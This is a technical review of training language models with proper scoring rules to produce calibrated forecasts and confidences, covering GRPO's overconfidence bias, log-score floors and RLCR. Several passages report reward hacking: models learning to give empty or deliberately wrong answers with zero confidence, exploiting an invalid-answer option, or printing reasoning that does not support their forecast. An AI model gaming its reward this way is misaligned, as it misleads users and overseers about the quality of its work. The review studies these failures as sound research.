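About four fifths of the improvement from 0.702 to 0.628 came from better reporting. The better articles made a smaller difference, but they helped other models besides AlphaBet. Two independent models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored about 0.01 better with them. The last column suggests that much of the better reporting consisted of being less overconfident. With no evidence, the untrained model scored worse than it would have by giving all the answers equal probability (about 0.77), and training removed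 most of this overconfidence.

Training on several dates per event also helped. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, and the difference was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also used the reward to train the model's search, with a smaller model and 2,113 Polymarket questions. Training reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, but the trained model's Brier score on 265 test questions was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same, at 0.256. The questions were hard by design, since the market price had to lie between 10% and 90% and the models couldn't see it. But the market prices scored 0.189, so better forecasts were possible.

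In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* for 2026, professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question. That lead was not statistically significant, and it was down from 20 points a year earlier. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a stronger claim for the models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024 and that the models might be copying market prices.

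### Five proper scores compared

All these projects used the Brier score as the reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues tested whether another proper score would produce a different forecaster. They trained gpt-oss-120b five times and changed only the reward. They used 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions, drawn from news between July 2024 and January 2026. Each run made 200 updates of 32 questions each, so it didn't use every training question. To keep each score's incentives intact, they subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by the spread.

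The rewards were the log score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two members of the beta family that Buja and colleagues had proposed for tailoring a score to its users. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near one half. Five answers to each test question gave these results:

| Training reward | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) | Average length in tokens |
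|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **0.513** | **0.043** | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.519 | 0.057 | **0.751** | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

AUC is the chance that an event that happened got a higher probability than one that didn't, so it measures how well the model ranks events but not its calibration. For comparison, 28.5% of the events in the test set happened, and giving every question that probability would result in a Brier score of 0.204.

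Four of the five rewards are too close to rank by accuracy, and only Beta(8,8) looks clearly worse. The log and Brier rewards each seem to produce the model that does best on that score, but the Brier-trained model's lead on the Brier score is only 0.0005, and it disappeared when Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each. The Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682 and averaged 0.1662, slightly worse than the log-trained models' 0.1651. The difference in AUC also disappeared. The other three rewards had only one run each. If we score one answer per question instead of five, Beta(2,8) has the best Brier score, by 0.0001.

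The calibration results were more robust. Over three runs each, the average calibration error was 0.043 for the log reward and 0.066 for the Brier reward, although the worst log run had a higher error than the best Brier run. With 965 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of around 0.03 by chance, so the log-trained models had little room to improve.

Models with similar scores can still make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that divides an improvement in the Brier score into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is the part of the variation between forecasts that tracks what happens, and *noise* is the part that doesn't. These are the estimated contributions of each part, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score:

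| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | **2.6** | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | **3.7** |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | **6.6** | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Reducing bias contributed the most to the improvement under every reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, and 73% of the training questions had resolved to "no". Much of what the models learned was therefore probably how rarely the events in such questions happen. Overestimating how often they happen is a large and common mistake, which noisy outcomes can correct quickly.

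In the three-run check, the Brier-trained models again had more information, while the log-trained models had less noise and less bias. More information improves the ranking and more noise worsens it, which may be why both had the same AUC. The difference could matter when choosing a model, because combining several answers removes some of the noise but can't add missing information. Taking the median of five answers helped the Brier-trained model slightly more, lowering its score by 0.0038, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained model. These are estimates from a fitted model and a handful of runs.

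### How one optimum leads to different forecasters

All five rewards are highest, on average, when the report x equals the true probability q. They differ in how strongly they pull a wrong report towards q. Using the threshold weights w from the theory of proper scores,

average change in reward per unit of change in x = w(x) × (q − x)

The weights of the five rewards are:

| Training reward | Weight at 0.05 | at 0.2 | at 0.5 | at 0.8 |
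|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 21 | 6.3 | 4 | 6.3 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0007 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.14 | 3.1 | 0.14 |

A flexible model with unlimited training would reach q regardless of the weights. In a run of 200 updates, however, the weights matter a great deal, because all the questions share the model's parameters and those with large weights have the most influence on each update.

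Beta(8,8) shows the effect most clearly. If the true probability is 5% and the model says 15%, the expected loss is about 0.00005, against 0.01 under the Brier score. Most events in these questions don't happen, so many of the forecasts should be low, and Beta(8,8) hardly corrects the model at low probabilities. That would explain why its calibration error stayed close to the untrained model's. Log and Beta(2,8), the two rewards with the largest weights at 0.05, also had the lowest calibration errors. This fits the explanation, but most of the rewards had only one run, so it could be a coincidence.

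The runs differed in more than their weights. The model trained on Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much per answer as the one trained on the spherical score, so the runs used very different amounts of computation. Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all five rewards, though some rewards might have worked better with a different rate.

Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score and suggested that the Brier score's limited range makes the updates less noisy. Suppose seven rollouts say 30% and one says 1%. If the event happens, the 1% rollout has an advantage of −0.43 under the Brier score and −2.98 under the log score. If it doesn't happen, the advantages are 0.08 and 0.30. A lower learning rate would shrink all the log-score updates, but the occasional large one would still be larger relative to the others than under the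 Brier score.

Mantic gave no figures for this comparison, and Turtel and colleagues reported no trouble with the log reward in their comparison of five scores. They treated forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1% and those above 99.9% as 99.9%, so no valid answer could score worse than −6.9. With such a limit, the log score seems a reasonable choice when calibration matters most. Training with the Brier score gave about the same accuracy and needs no limit.

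### Where single outcomes failed

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state the chance that a team would win an American football game, given the situation at a particular play. Rewarding the model with a Brier score based on who won made its calibration worse.

They blame two mechanisms. The result of a single game is a noisy substitute for the win probability, so each update pulls the model's forecast towards that result. The update also changes the likelihood of every word in the response, so a bad argument becomes more likely if its forecast happens to score well. In their experiments, the reasoning became incoherent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a related danger, that training may favor reasoning that explains the known outcome over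 reasoning that the evidence supported at the time.

Singh and colleagues replaced the single result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. If the true chance is 30%, a single result typically differs from it by 46 percentage points, and the average of 100 independent results by 4.6. To protect the model's reasoning, they either had it answer without reasoning or used a *gradient mask*, which lets the training update change the final forecast but not the words before it. The version without reasoning became as well calibrated as the betting market.

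An earlier experiment also found that models learn slowly from single outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. He rewarded one copy of a small model for coming close to the answer, and another for coming close to a random draw that was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first copy got about 75% of the answers right and the second about 65%. A third copy, rewarded only for writing its answer in the correct format, got 67.5%, so training on the random draws gave no improvement over training on format alone.

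When Levy trained models on real questions with known outcomes, they ended up predicting 50% every time. They learned much faster when he used Polymarket's prices as the targets instead. But a model trained to match prices learns to reproduce traders' estimates, and a score that measures agreement with the market can't show whether the model predicts outcomes better than the traders do.

Single outcomes probably worked for the other groups in large part because they had more independent outcomes. Levy's arithmetic test had 512, barely enough to tell 30% from 40% even if every question had been the same, while Turtel and colleagues used up to 110,000 questions in 2025. A football game has well over a hundred plays that all share one result, so if many of the training plays came from the same games, the model had far fewer independent outcomes than plays to learn from.

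The training algorithm may also have contributed. In October 2026, Levy added a note saying that he had divided the rewards by their spread, which other researchers had since found to harm calibration, and that this weakened his results on single outcomes.

The studies also judged success by different standards. Singh and colleagues compared their model with a betting market, while the more optimistic results mostly describe improvements over an untrained model. The 14-billion-parameter model from 2025 would also have failed against a market, since its Brier score was 0.039 worse than Polymarket's.

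The studies conflict less than they seem to on the damage to reasoning. Turtel and colleagues (2025) also saw responses that switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. They made these problems less common by penalizing text in other languages, gibberish and missing explanations. But these penalties can miss a fluent argument that doesn't support the final number, so a good Brier score is little evidence that the reasoning printed above a forecast led to it.

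Singh and colleagues' remedy for the noise depends on having many similar cases. Thousands of football teams have been a touchdown behind late in a game, so we can calculate how often they won. Nobody can calculate such a rate for the tariffs on India, so for questions like that a model has to learn from the single outcomes of many different events.

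## 2025 and 2026: how the training algorithm can shift the reported probability

A strictly proper score gives the honest probability the highest expected reward, but reinforcement learning algorithms convert rewards into advantages before updating the model. One widely used conversion gives overconfident forecasts a higher average advantage than honest ones.

### The two steps of GRPO

Several of the forecasting projects described above used versions of *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The model writes a group of G rollouts for each question, and the algorithm computes

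advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean.

Subtracting the mean preserves a proper score's incentive to report honestly. All G rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome, and the algorithm subtracts the same number from each reward. Because that number includes the rollout's own reward with a weight of 1/G, every average advantage is scaled by (G − 1)/G. With eight rollouts, the factor is 7/8 for every report and every outcome, so the honest report still has the highest average advantage.

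The division is different. Suppose three rollouts report 60%, 70% and 80% for an event whose true chance is 70%, and the reward is minus the Brier score:

| Report | Mean subtracted, event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Also divided, event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.063 | 0.137 | −0.003 | −1.29 | 1.19 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.007 | **0.007** | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
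| 0.8 | 0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | 1.15 | −1.25 | **0.43** |

Before the division, the report of 80% gains a little when the event happens and loses a lot when it doesn't, and the rare large losses cancel the frequent small gains. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.049 if the event happens and 0.114 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes the gains and losses about equally large, so the gains outweigh the losses because they are more frequent.

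The division does less harm in mathematics, where each problem's right answer is fixed. It changes how much each problem counts, but not which answer earns the highest reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that problems that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong count for more, because their rewards vary little. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recounts that a variant called Dr. GRPO dropped the division in March 2025 because of this bias. A forecasting question, by contrast, has at least two possible outcomes, and the divisor depends on which one occurs.

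### How far the target moves

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that the division multiplies each outcome's weight by roughly one over the spread of the rewards under that outcome. When the reports are close together, a short calculation gives the size of the shift.

Let q be the true probability, and let the reports cluster near p with a small standard deviation s. For any smooth proper score with threshold weight w, raising the report slightly changes the reward at the rate w(p)(1 − p) if the event happens and −w(p)p if it doesn't. So

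spread of rewards if the event happens ≈ s × w(p) × (1 − p)

spread of rewards if it doesn't ≈ s × w(p) × p

After the division, the event counts with weight q / (s × w(p) × (1 − p)) instead of q, and its absence counts with weight (1 − q) / (s × w(p) × p) instead of 1 − q. The factors s and w(p) appear in both weights and cancel. Rescaling the two weights so that they add up to 1 gives the probability that the algorithm now rewards the model for reporting:

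effective target = qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

The formula doesn't depend on the choice of score, so switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of the effective target are the odds of q times the odds of p.

Suppose the model's reports already cluster at the true probability of 0.70. The odds are 7/3, and squaring them gives target odds of 49/9, or a probability of 0.845. If the reports keep moving to the target, it rises to 0.927, then 0.967, and so on towards 1. In actual training the target moves continuously with the reports, but it always stays above them. For an event with a true chance below one half, the same process leads to 0. At one half, the target equals the reported probability wherever the reports cluster, so a model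 that gives a coin toss an 80% chance gets no correction on average.

Absolute error also pushes reports to these values for a yes-or-no event. The two match because any smooth score is nearly a straight line over a narrow range of reports, and the division makes that line equally steep for both outcomes. The result is absolute error up to a constant factor. A model trained this way ends up reporting the median of the outcome, 0 or 1, even though its reward is a strictly proper score.

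The formula assumes that the reports are close together and that the group is large enough for its standard deviation to be typical. The shift can disappear if the reports are far apart. When they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, the two outcomes produce equal standard deviations by symmetry. Bereket and Leskovec checked this numerically for a true probability of 0.7 and groups of 1,000 reports. The divided advantages were nearly correct when the reports were evenly spread. They favored overconfident reports when the reports clustered around 0.7, and favored them even more when the reports were already too high. The problem therefore grows as the model's reports converge.

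No approximation is needed for groups of two because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The report closer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1. If the event has a 70% chance of happening, the higher report gets the +1 in 70% of cases, even when it is 99% and the other is 70%.

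### Experiments on news questions and genes

The first evidence of the problem came from Turtel and colleagues' May 2025 study of news questions, in which they trained one model with standard GRPO and another without the division. The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for the other model. Their explanation, similar to the one in the table above, was that the division removes the large penalties for rare, confident mistakes. The share of extreme forecasts is weak evidence by itself, because extreme forecasts were appropriate for some of the test questions, such as whether the day's highest temperature in London would be between 37 and 38°F. But the version without the division, trained on the larger set of questions, had a calibration error of 0.054, much closer to the market's than to o1's.

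Three months later, Bereket and Leskovec isolated the cause in a simulation with known probabilities. They randomly assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a probability drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, and used it to draw a yes or no for each question. A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model and selected one of 99 reports, from 1% to 99%, for each category. The reward was the log score.

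With the division, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. In theory, the error with the division should be about 0.24, because true probabilities drawn evenly between one half and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below the reported 0.99.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of a real experiment in which biologists had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model had to state the chance that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes whose reduction was not in the training data.

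| Training algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Accuracy, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Ranking (AUC), genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | **0.002** | 0.75 | **0.036** | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | **0.002** | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts, and PPO subtracts a second network's prediction. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation.

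Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the reported probability is on the correct side of 0.5. It hardly changes, because the division pushes reported probabilities away from 0.5 but rarely across it. A team that monitored only accuracy would therefore miss the problem.

The gap on the gene data is partly due to when Bereket and Leskovec measured it. They tested standard GRPO at the stage of training where the other three methods did best, although its results on separate validation data had started to worsen much earlier. Stopping its training earlier would probably have produced a smaller error. They also tested whether *clipping*, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can change the model, contributed to the error. It made almost no difference in the simulation, even at very strict settings.

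The division pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it probably doesn't explain why Levy's models settled there on real questions. It could have contributed more to their failures in his arithmetic test, by pulling the answers towards 0 and 100.

### Questions with several answers

Bereket and Leskovec trained models only on yes-or-no outcomes and only with the log score. Ye and colleagues extended both the theory and the experiments in their work on AlphaBet. Suppose a question has several possible answers, and the forecaster's evidence supports probability q(k) for answer k. Let σ(k) be the standard deviation, across the model's reports, of the reward it would get if k turned out to be correct. They proved that, as the group grows, the divided update points towards

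effective target for answer k = [q(k) / σ(k)] / (sum of q(j) / σ(j) over all answers j)

apart from a small constant that the program adds to each σ to avoid dividing by zero. The target equals q only if all the σ(k) are equal. The theorem describes one update, with the evidence held fixed, and the target changes as the model does.

With several answers, the division doesn't always cause overconfidence. Suppose candidates A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of winning an election, and the reports cluster around these numbers. Under the log score, σ(k) is roughly the spread of the reports for k divided by the probability of k. If the reports vary by 5 percentage points for every candidate, the effective target is 66%, 24% and 11%, so the forecast becomes too confident in A. If they vary by only 1 point for C but still by 5 for A and B, the target is 46%, 17% and 37%, so the target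 for C is almost double its actual chance. This can't happen with only two answers, because their reported probabilities always vary by the same amount.

To test the effect, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, with the Brier score or the log score as the reward and with or without the division. After 39 training steps, the 3,188 forecasts from each run gave these results:

| Reward | Division | Brier score (0 to 2) | Log score | Unusable forecasts |
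|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | **0.673** | **−1.515** | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The two runs with the log reward give a cleaner comparison because unusable forecasts were equally rare in both. The division still left the model with a worse Brier score than it had before any training (0.731). With the Brier reward, about half of the gap between the two runs' Brier scores comes from the 121 unusable forecasts, which were scored as the worst possible. Without them, the scores would be about 0.71 and 0.67.

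The division did not significantly change how often the model's top answer was right. It mainly harmed calibration, making the forecasts in these runs too confident. Each setting had only one run, but the results agree with the theory and with the earlier experiments, so the case against the division in forecasting is strong. Other work on calibration has dropped the division too. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the further reason that it can magnify tiny differences in reward. A group whose reports all lie within one percentage point gets updates about as large as a group whose reports differ by up to thirty points.

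Even without the division, the choice of which groups to learn from can introduce a bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards of 0 or 1, where a group provides no learning signal if all its rewards are equal. Subtracting the mean gives the right advantage on average over all groups, but not over the groups left after excluding those without a signal. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this.

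For yes-or-no forecasts, skipping groups with identical rewards is harmless, because the reports in such groups are identical whatever the outcome. But skipping groups with nearly identical rewards can lower the forecasts. For example, the Brier rewards for reports of 70% and 80% differ by 0.05 if the event happens and by 0.15 if it doesn't. A program that skipped every group whose rewards differed by less than 0.1 would learn from these reports only when the event didn't happen, so its forecasts would fall.

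### Floors under the log score

Programs that use the log score as a reward cap its infinite penalty, and how they cap it determines whether the score is still proper.

Ye and colleagues replaced the probability of the actual outcome with 0.1% whenever it was lower than that. They point out that this score isn't proper, because a forecaster can call an event impossible without risking the full penalty. A report of zero gets a perfect score of 0 if the event doesn't happen and only −6.9 if it does. Zero therefore has the best expected score for any event with a chance below about 0.27%, nearly three times the floor. With a floor of 1%, the same would be true of any event with a chance below about 2.7%.

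In their comparison of five scores, Turtel and colleagues instead applied the limit to the report itself, so a report of zero gets the same score as a report of 0.1%, whatever the outcome. An honest report is still among the best, but the score can't distinguish between probabilities below 0.1%. Bereket and Leskovec avoided the issue by telling the model to answer with a number from 1 to 99.

This matters little for everyday questions, where few events have chances below 0.3%, but it would matter for a model meant to warn of rare disasters, whose users need to distinguish a 1 in 500 chance from zero.

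### Penalties for malformed answers

When a model fails to give a usable probability, the program still has to assign a reward. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues used −1 in training, the worst possible Brier reward. In evaluation they gave such answers a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for an answer of 50%. If they had used a reward of −0.25 in training, an overconfident model that averaged worse than that on hard questions could have improved its reward by writing nonsense, which may be easier to learn than good calibration.

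In 2026 the researchers set the penalty for a malformed answer to −1 under the Brier score and −8 under the log score, so that such an answer never scored better than the worst valid forecast.

Ye and colleagues prove that such penalties don't change the best policy, provided that some policy with the best possible forecasts also passes every format check. Penalties can only lower the total reward, so no policy can earn more reward than one that forecasts as well as possible and is never penalized. The condition fails if the format rules out the honest answer, for example by accepting only multiples of 10%. The proof covers only the best policy, not the updates made during training.

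Those updates can go wrong when a program combines format penalties with division by the standard deviation. If a malformed answer with a reward of −1 joins the earlier group of 60%, 70% and 80%, the standard deviation of the rewards becomes 0.39 if the event happens and 0.24 if it doesn't. Without the malformed answer, the spread was larger when the event didn't happen. The effective target for the three valid reports drops to about 0.59, below the true probability of 0.70. A few malformed answers can therefore reverse the direction of the bias, while subtracting the mean without dividing would still favor the honest report.

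### Staying close to the original model

Many training programs also penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior, to keep its language fluent and its training stable. The penalty is a coefficient β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of writing a response to the original model's, averaged over responses the new model writes.

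*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so the reward minus β times the logarithm of (new probability / old probability) must be the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(expected reward / β)

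The reward here is an expected value because the model can't see the outcome when it answers. Under the Brier score, the expected reward of a report x is −(x − q)² plus a constant, so the formula multiplies the old model's distribution of reports by a bell curve centered on q with standard deviation √(β/2).

If the old model used all probabilities equally often, the best policy would scatter its reports around q. With β = 0.005, the standard deviation would be 5 percentage points, which adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. The error is larger if the old model favored probabilities far from q. Suppose its reports for a certain kind of question formed a bell curve around 50%, also with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the true chance is 70%. The best policy under the penalty then centers its reports on 60%, halfway between the two. Unlimited training wouldn't remove this error,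 because this policy maximizes the combined objective.

The effect depends on how the program applies the penalty. Turtel and colleagues started with β = 0.005 in 2025, but they regularly replaced the original model with the current one as the point of comparison, which slows the model's changes without tying it permanently to its old forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec used a fixed coefficient of 0.001 on the gene data and still got calibrated forecasts whenever they left out the division.

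Removing the division also makes a given penalty stronger relative to the reward. In the group of 60%, 70% and 80%, the division had multiplied the advantages by about 9 or 20, depending on the outcome, so without it the same β has that many times more relative weight. A coefficient that was negligible under standard GRPO can then start to limit how far training moves the forecasts. Ye and colleagues set β to zero. Turtel and colleagues did the same in their 2026 comparison, arguing that the penalty would keep the model close to the old one at the expense of forecast quality.

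## 2025 and 2026: rewarding an answer and a confidence together

Many questions about the future come without a list of possible answers. For example, a forecaster asked who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine has to give a name, and can add a probability that the name is right. In a yes-or-no question the event is fixed, but here the model chooses the answer and then states a probability for its own choice. A badly designed reward can therefore encourage the model to choose an answer whose probability is easy to state accurately, such as one that is certainly wrong.

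### Correctness alone

The usual reward for a language model that answers questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the reward for exact hits, the best report is the most probable answer. A model that gives answer A a 40% chance and B a 35% chance answers A, just as it would if A's chance were 99%. Any confidence the model also states has no effect on the reward, so training doesn't correct it.

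Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions to make the answers uncertain. The trained model got 63% of its test questions right, but nearly all its stated confidences were above 90%. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. Its confidences were also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

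Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the same reward encourages guessing. If "I don't know" scores 0, like a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They also attribute errors to learning from text full of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. The grading helps explain why later training doesn't remove those errors.

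### A penalty for wrong answers

Exams sometimes discourage guessing by deducting marks for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model's answer is right with probability q, the expected reward for giving it is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

The expected score is positive when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. To set the threshold at t, the examiner makes the penalty t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model doesn't have to infer the penalty for a wrong answer.

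An answer then shows only that the model's confidence is above the threshold. With a 75% threshold, an answer with a 76% chance of being right looks the same as one with a 99% chance. A user could learn more by repeating the question with different thresholds to see when the model starts to abstain, but only if the threshold affects whether the model answers.

The first attempt to train this failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on randomly chosen thresholds refused about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at zero. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which also distorts reported probabilities. Suppose some rollouts in a group give the same answer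 and the rest abstain. The group then has only two different rewards, and the division rescales a gap of 1 and a gap of 9 to the same size. Training then rewards a right answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one, so it favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the question sets a threshold of 90%.

The method worked much better without the division and with smaller rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions on which He and colleagues' model abstained from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested.

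### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), asks for the confidence directly. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence x:

reward = 1 − (1 − x)² if the answer is right

reward = −x² if the answer is wrong

If the answer is right with probability q, then

expected reward = q × (2x − x²) − (1 − q) × x² = q² − (x − q)²

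For any answer, the best confidence x is q, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then q², which rises with q, so the model does best by choosing its most probable answer. If the candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, reporting those probabilities as confidences gives expected rewards of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. An answer that is certainly wrong, reported with zero confidence, gets a reward of 0.

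RLCR is closely related to the exam with penalties. If the model took the exam at every threshold at once, answering at all thresholds below its stated confidence x and abstaining at the rest, the RLCR reward would be the sum of its marks, with the mark at each threshold t weighted by 2(1 − t). Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that smooth rewards for an answer and a confidence give both incentives only if they have this form, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

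### When a wrong answer pays

The reward needs the correctness term. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report has an expected reward of −q(1 − q), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and a wrong answer is much easier to guarantee. When Damani and colleagues continued training their correctness-trained model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and ended up with a perfect Brier score and zero accuracy.

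Adding a correctness reward of 1 solves this for the Brier score but not for the log score. With the log score, the expected reward of an honest report is

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is q minus the *entropy* of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is. These are the expected rewards for honest reports:

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness with Brier | Correctness with log |
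|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The last column is negative for every chance between zero and about 0.65. A model that assigns its best answer a 60% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of −0.07 if it gives that answer, and 0 if it gives an answer to which it assigns no chance and reports a confidence of zero. The reported confidence matches the model's probability in both cases, but the second forecast is useless.

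Damani and colleagues' theorem says which proper scores are safe. Let b be the reward for a right answer, and let L₁(q) and L₀(q) be the losses for stating q when the answer turns out right or wrong. Because the score is proper, a tiny change in the confidence around its honest value hardly affects the expected reward. What matters is that a slightly more probable answer is right slightly more often, so

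slope of the honest expected reward = b − (L₁(q) − L₀(q))

The model never gains by choosing a less probable answer if L₁(q) − L₀(q) is at most b for every q. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so b = 1 is just enough. For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite reward for correctness is enough.

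In practice, a larger reward would remove most of the problem. With b = 5, the log version favors less probable answers only when their chances are below 0.7%. If the program also limits the stated confidence to between 0.1% and 99.9%, the log scores for a right and a wrong answer can't differ by more than 6.9, so b = 7 is always safe. The Brier version becomes unsafe if its penalty is too heavy. Doubling the penalty makes the expected reward 2q² − q, which is negative for any answer with less than an even chance. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on unsafe rewards learned to exploit them on some questions in practical datasets.

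### The experiments with RLCR

To test the log version, Damani and colleagues built a game where the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and must predict the next draw. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The model trained on the log version did so almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier version, the model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had a calibration error of 0.02.

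On HotpotQA the log version didn't collapse. The table compares it with the other methods, both on HotpotQA and on six datasets that the models hadn't trained on:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
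| Correctness, with a second model for confidence | **63.0%** | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| RLCR, Brier | 62.1% | **0.03** | **56.2%** | **0.21** |
| RLCR, log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | **0.21** |

Damani and colleagues think that whether a model exploits the log version depends on the data and the model's size. The game probably made exploiting it easy, because the instructions mentioned the invalid answer and the chances of a correct prediction were low.

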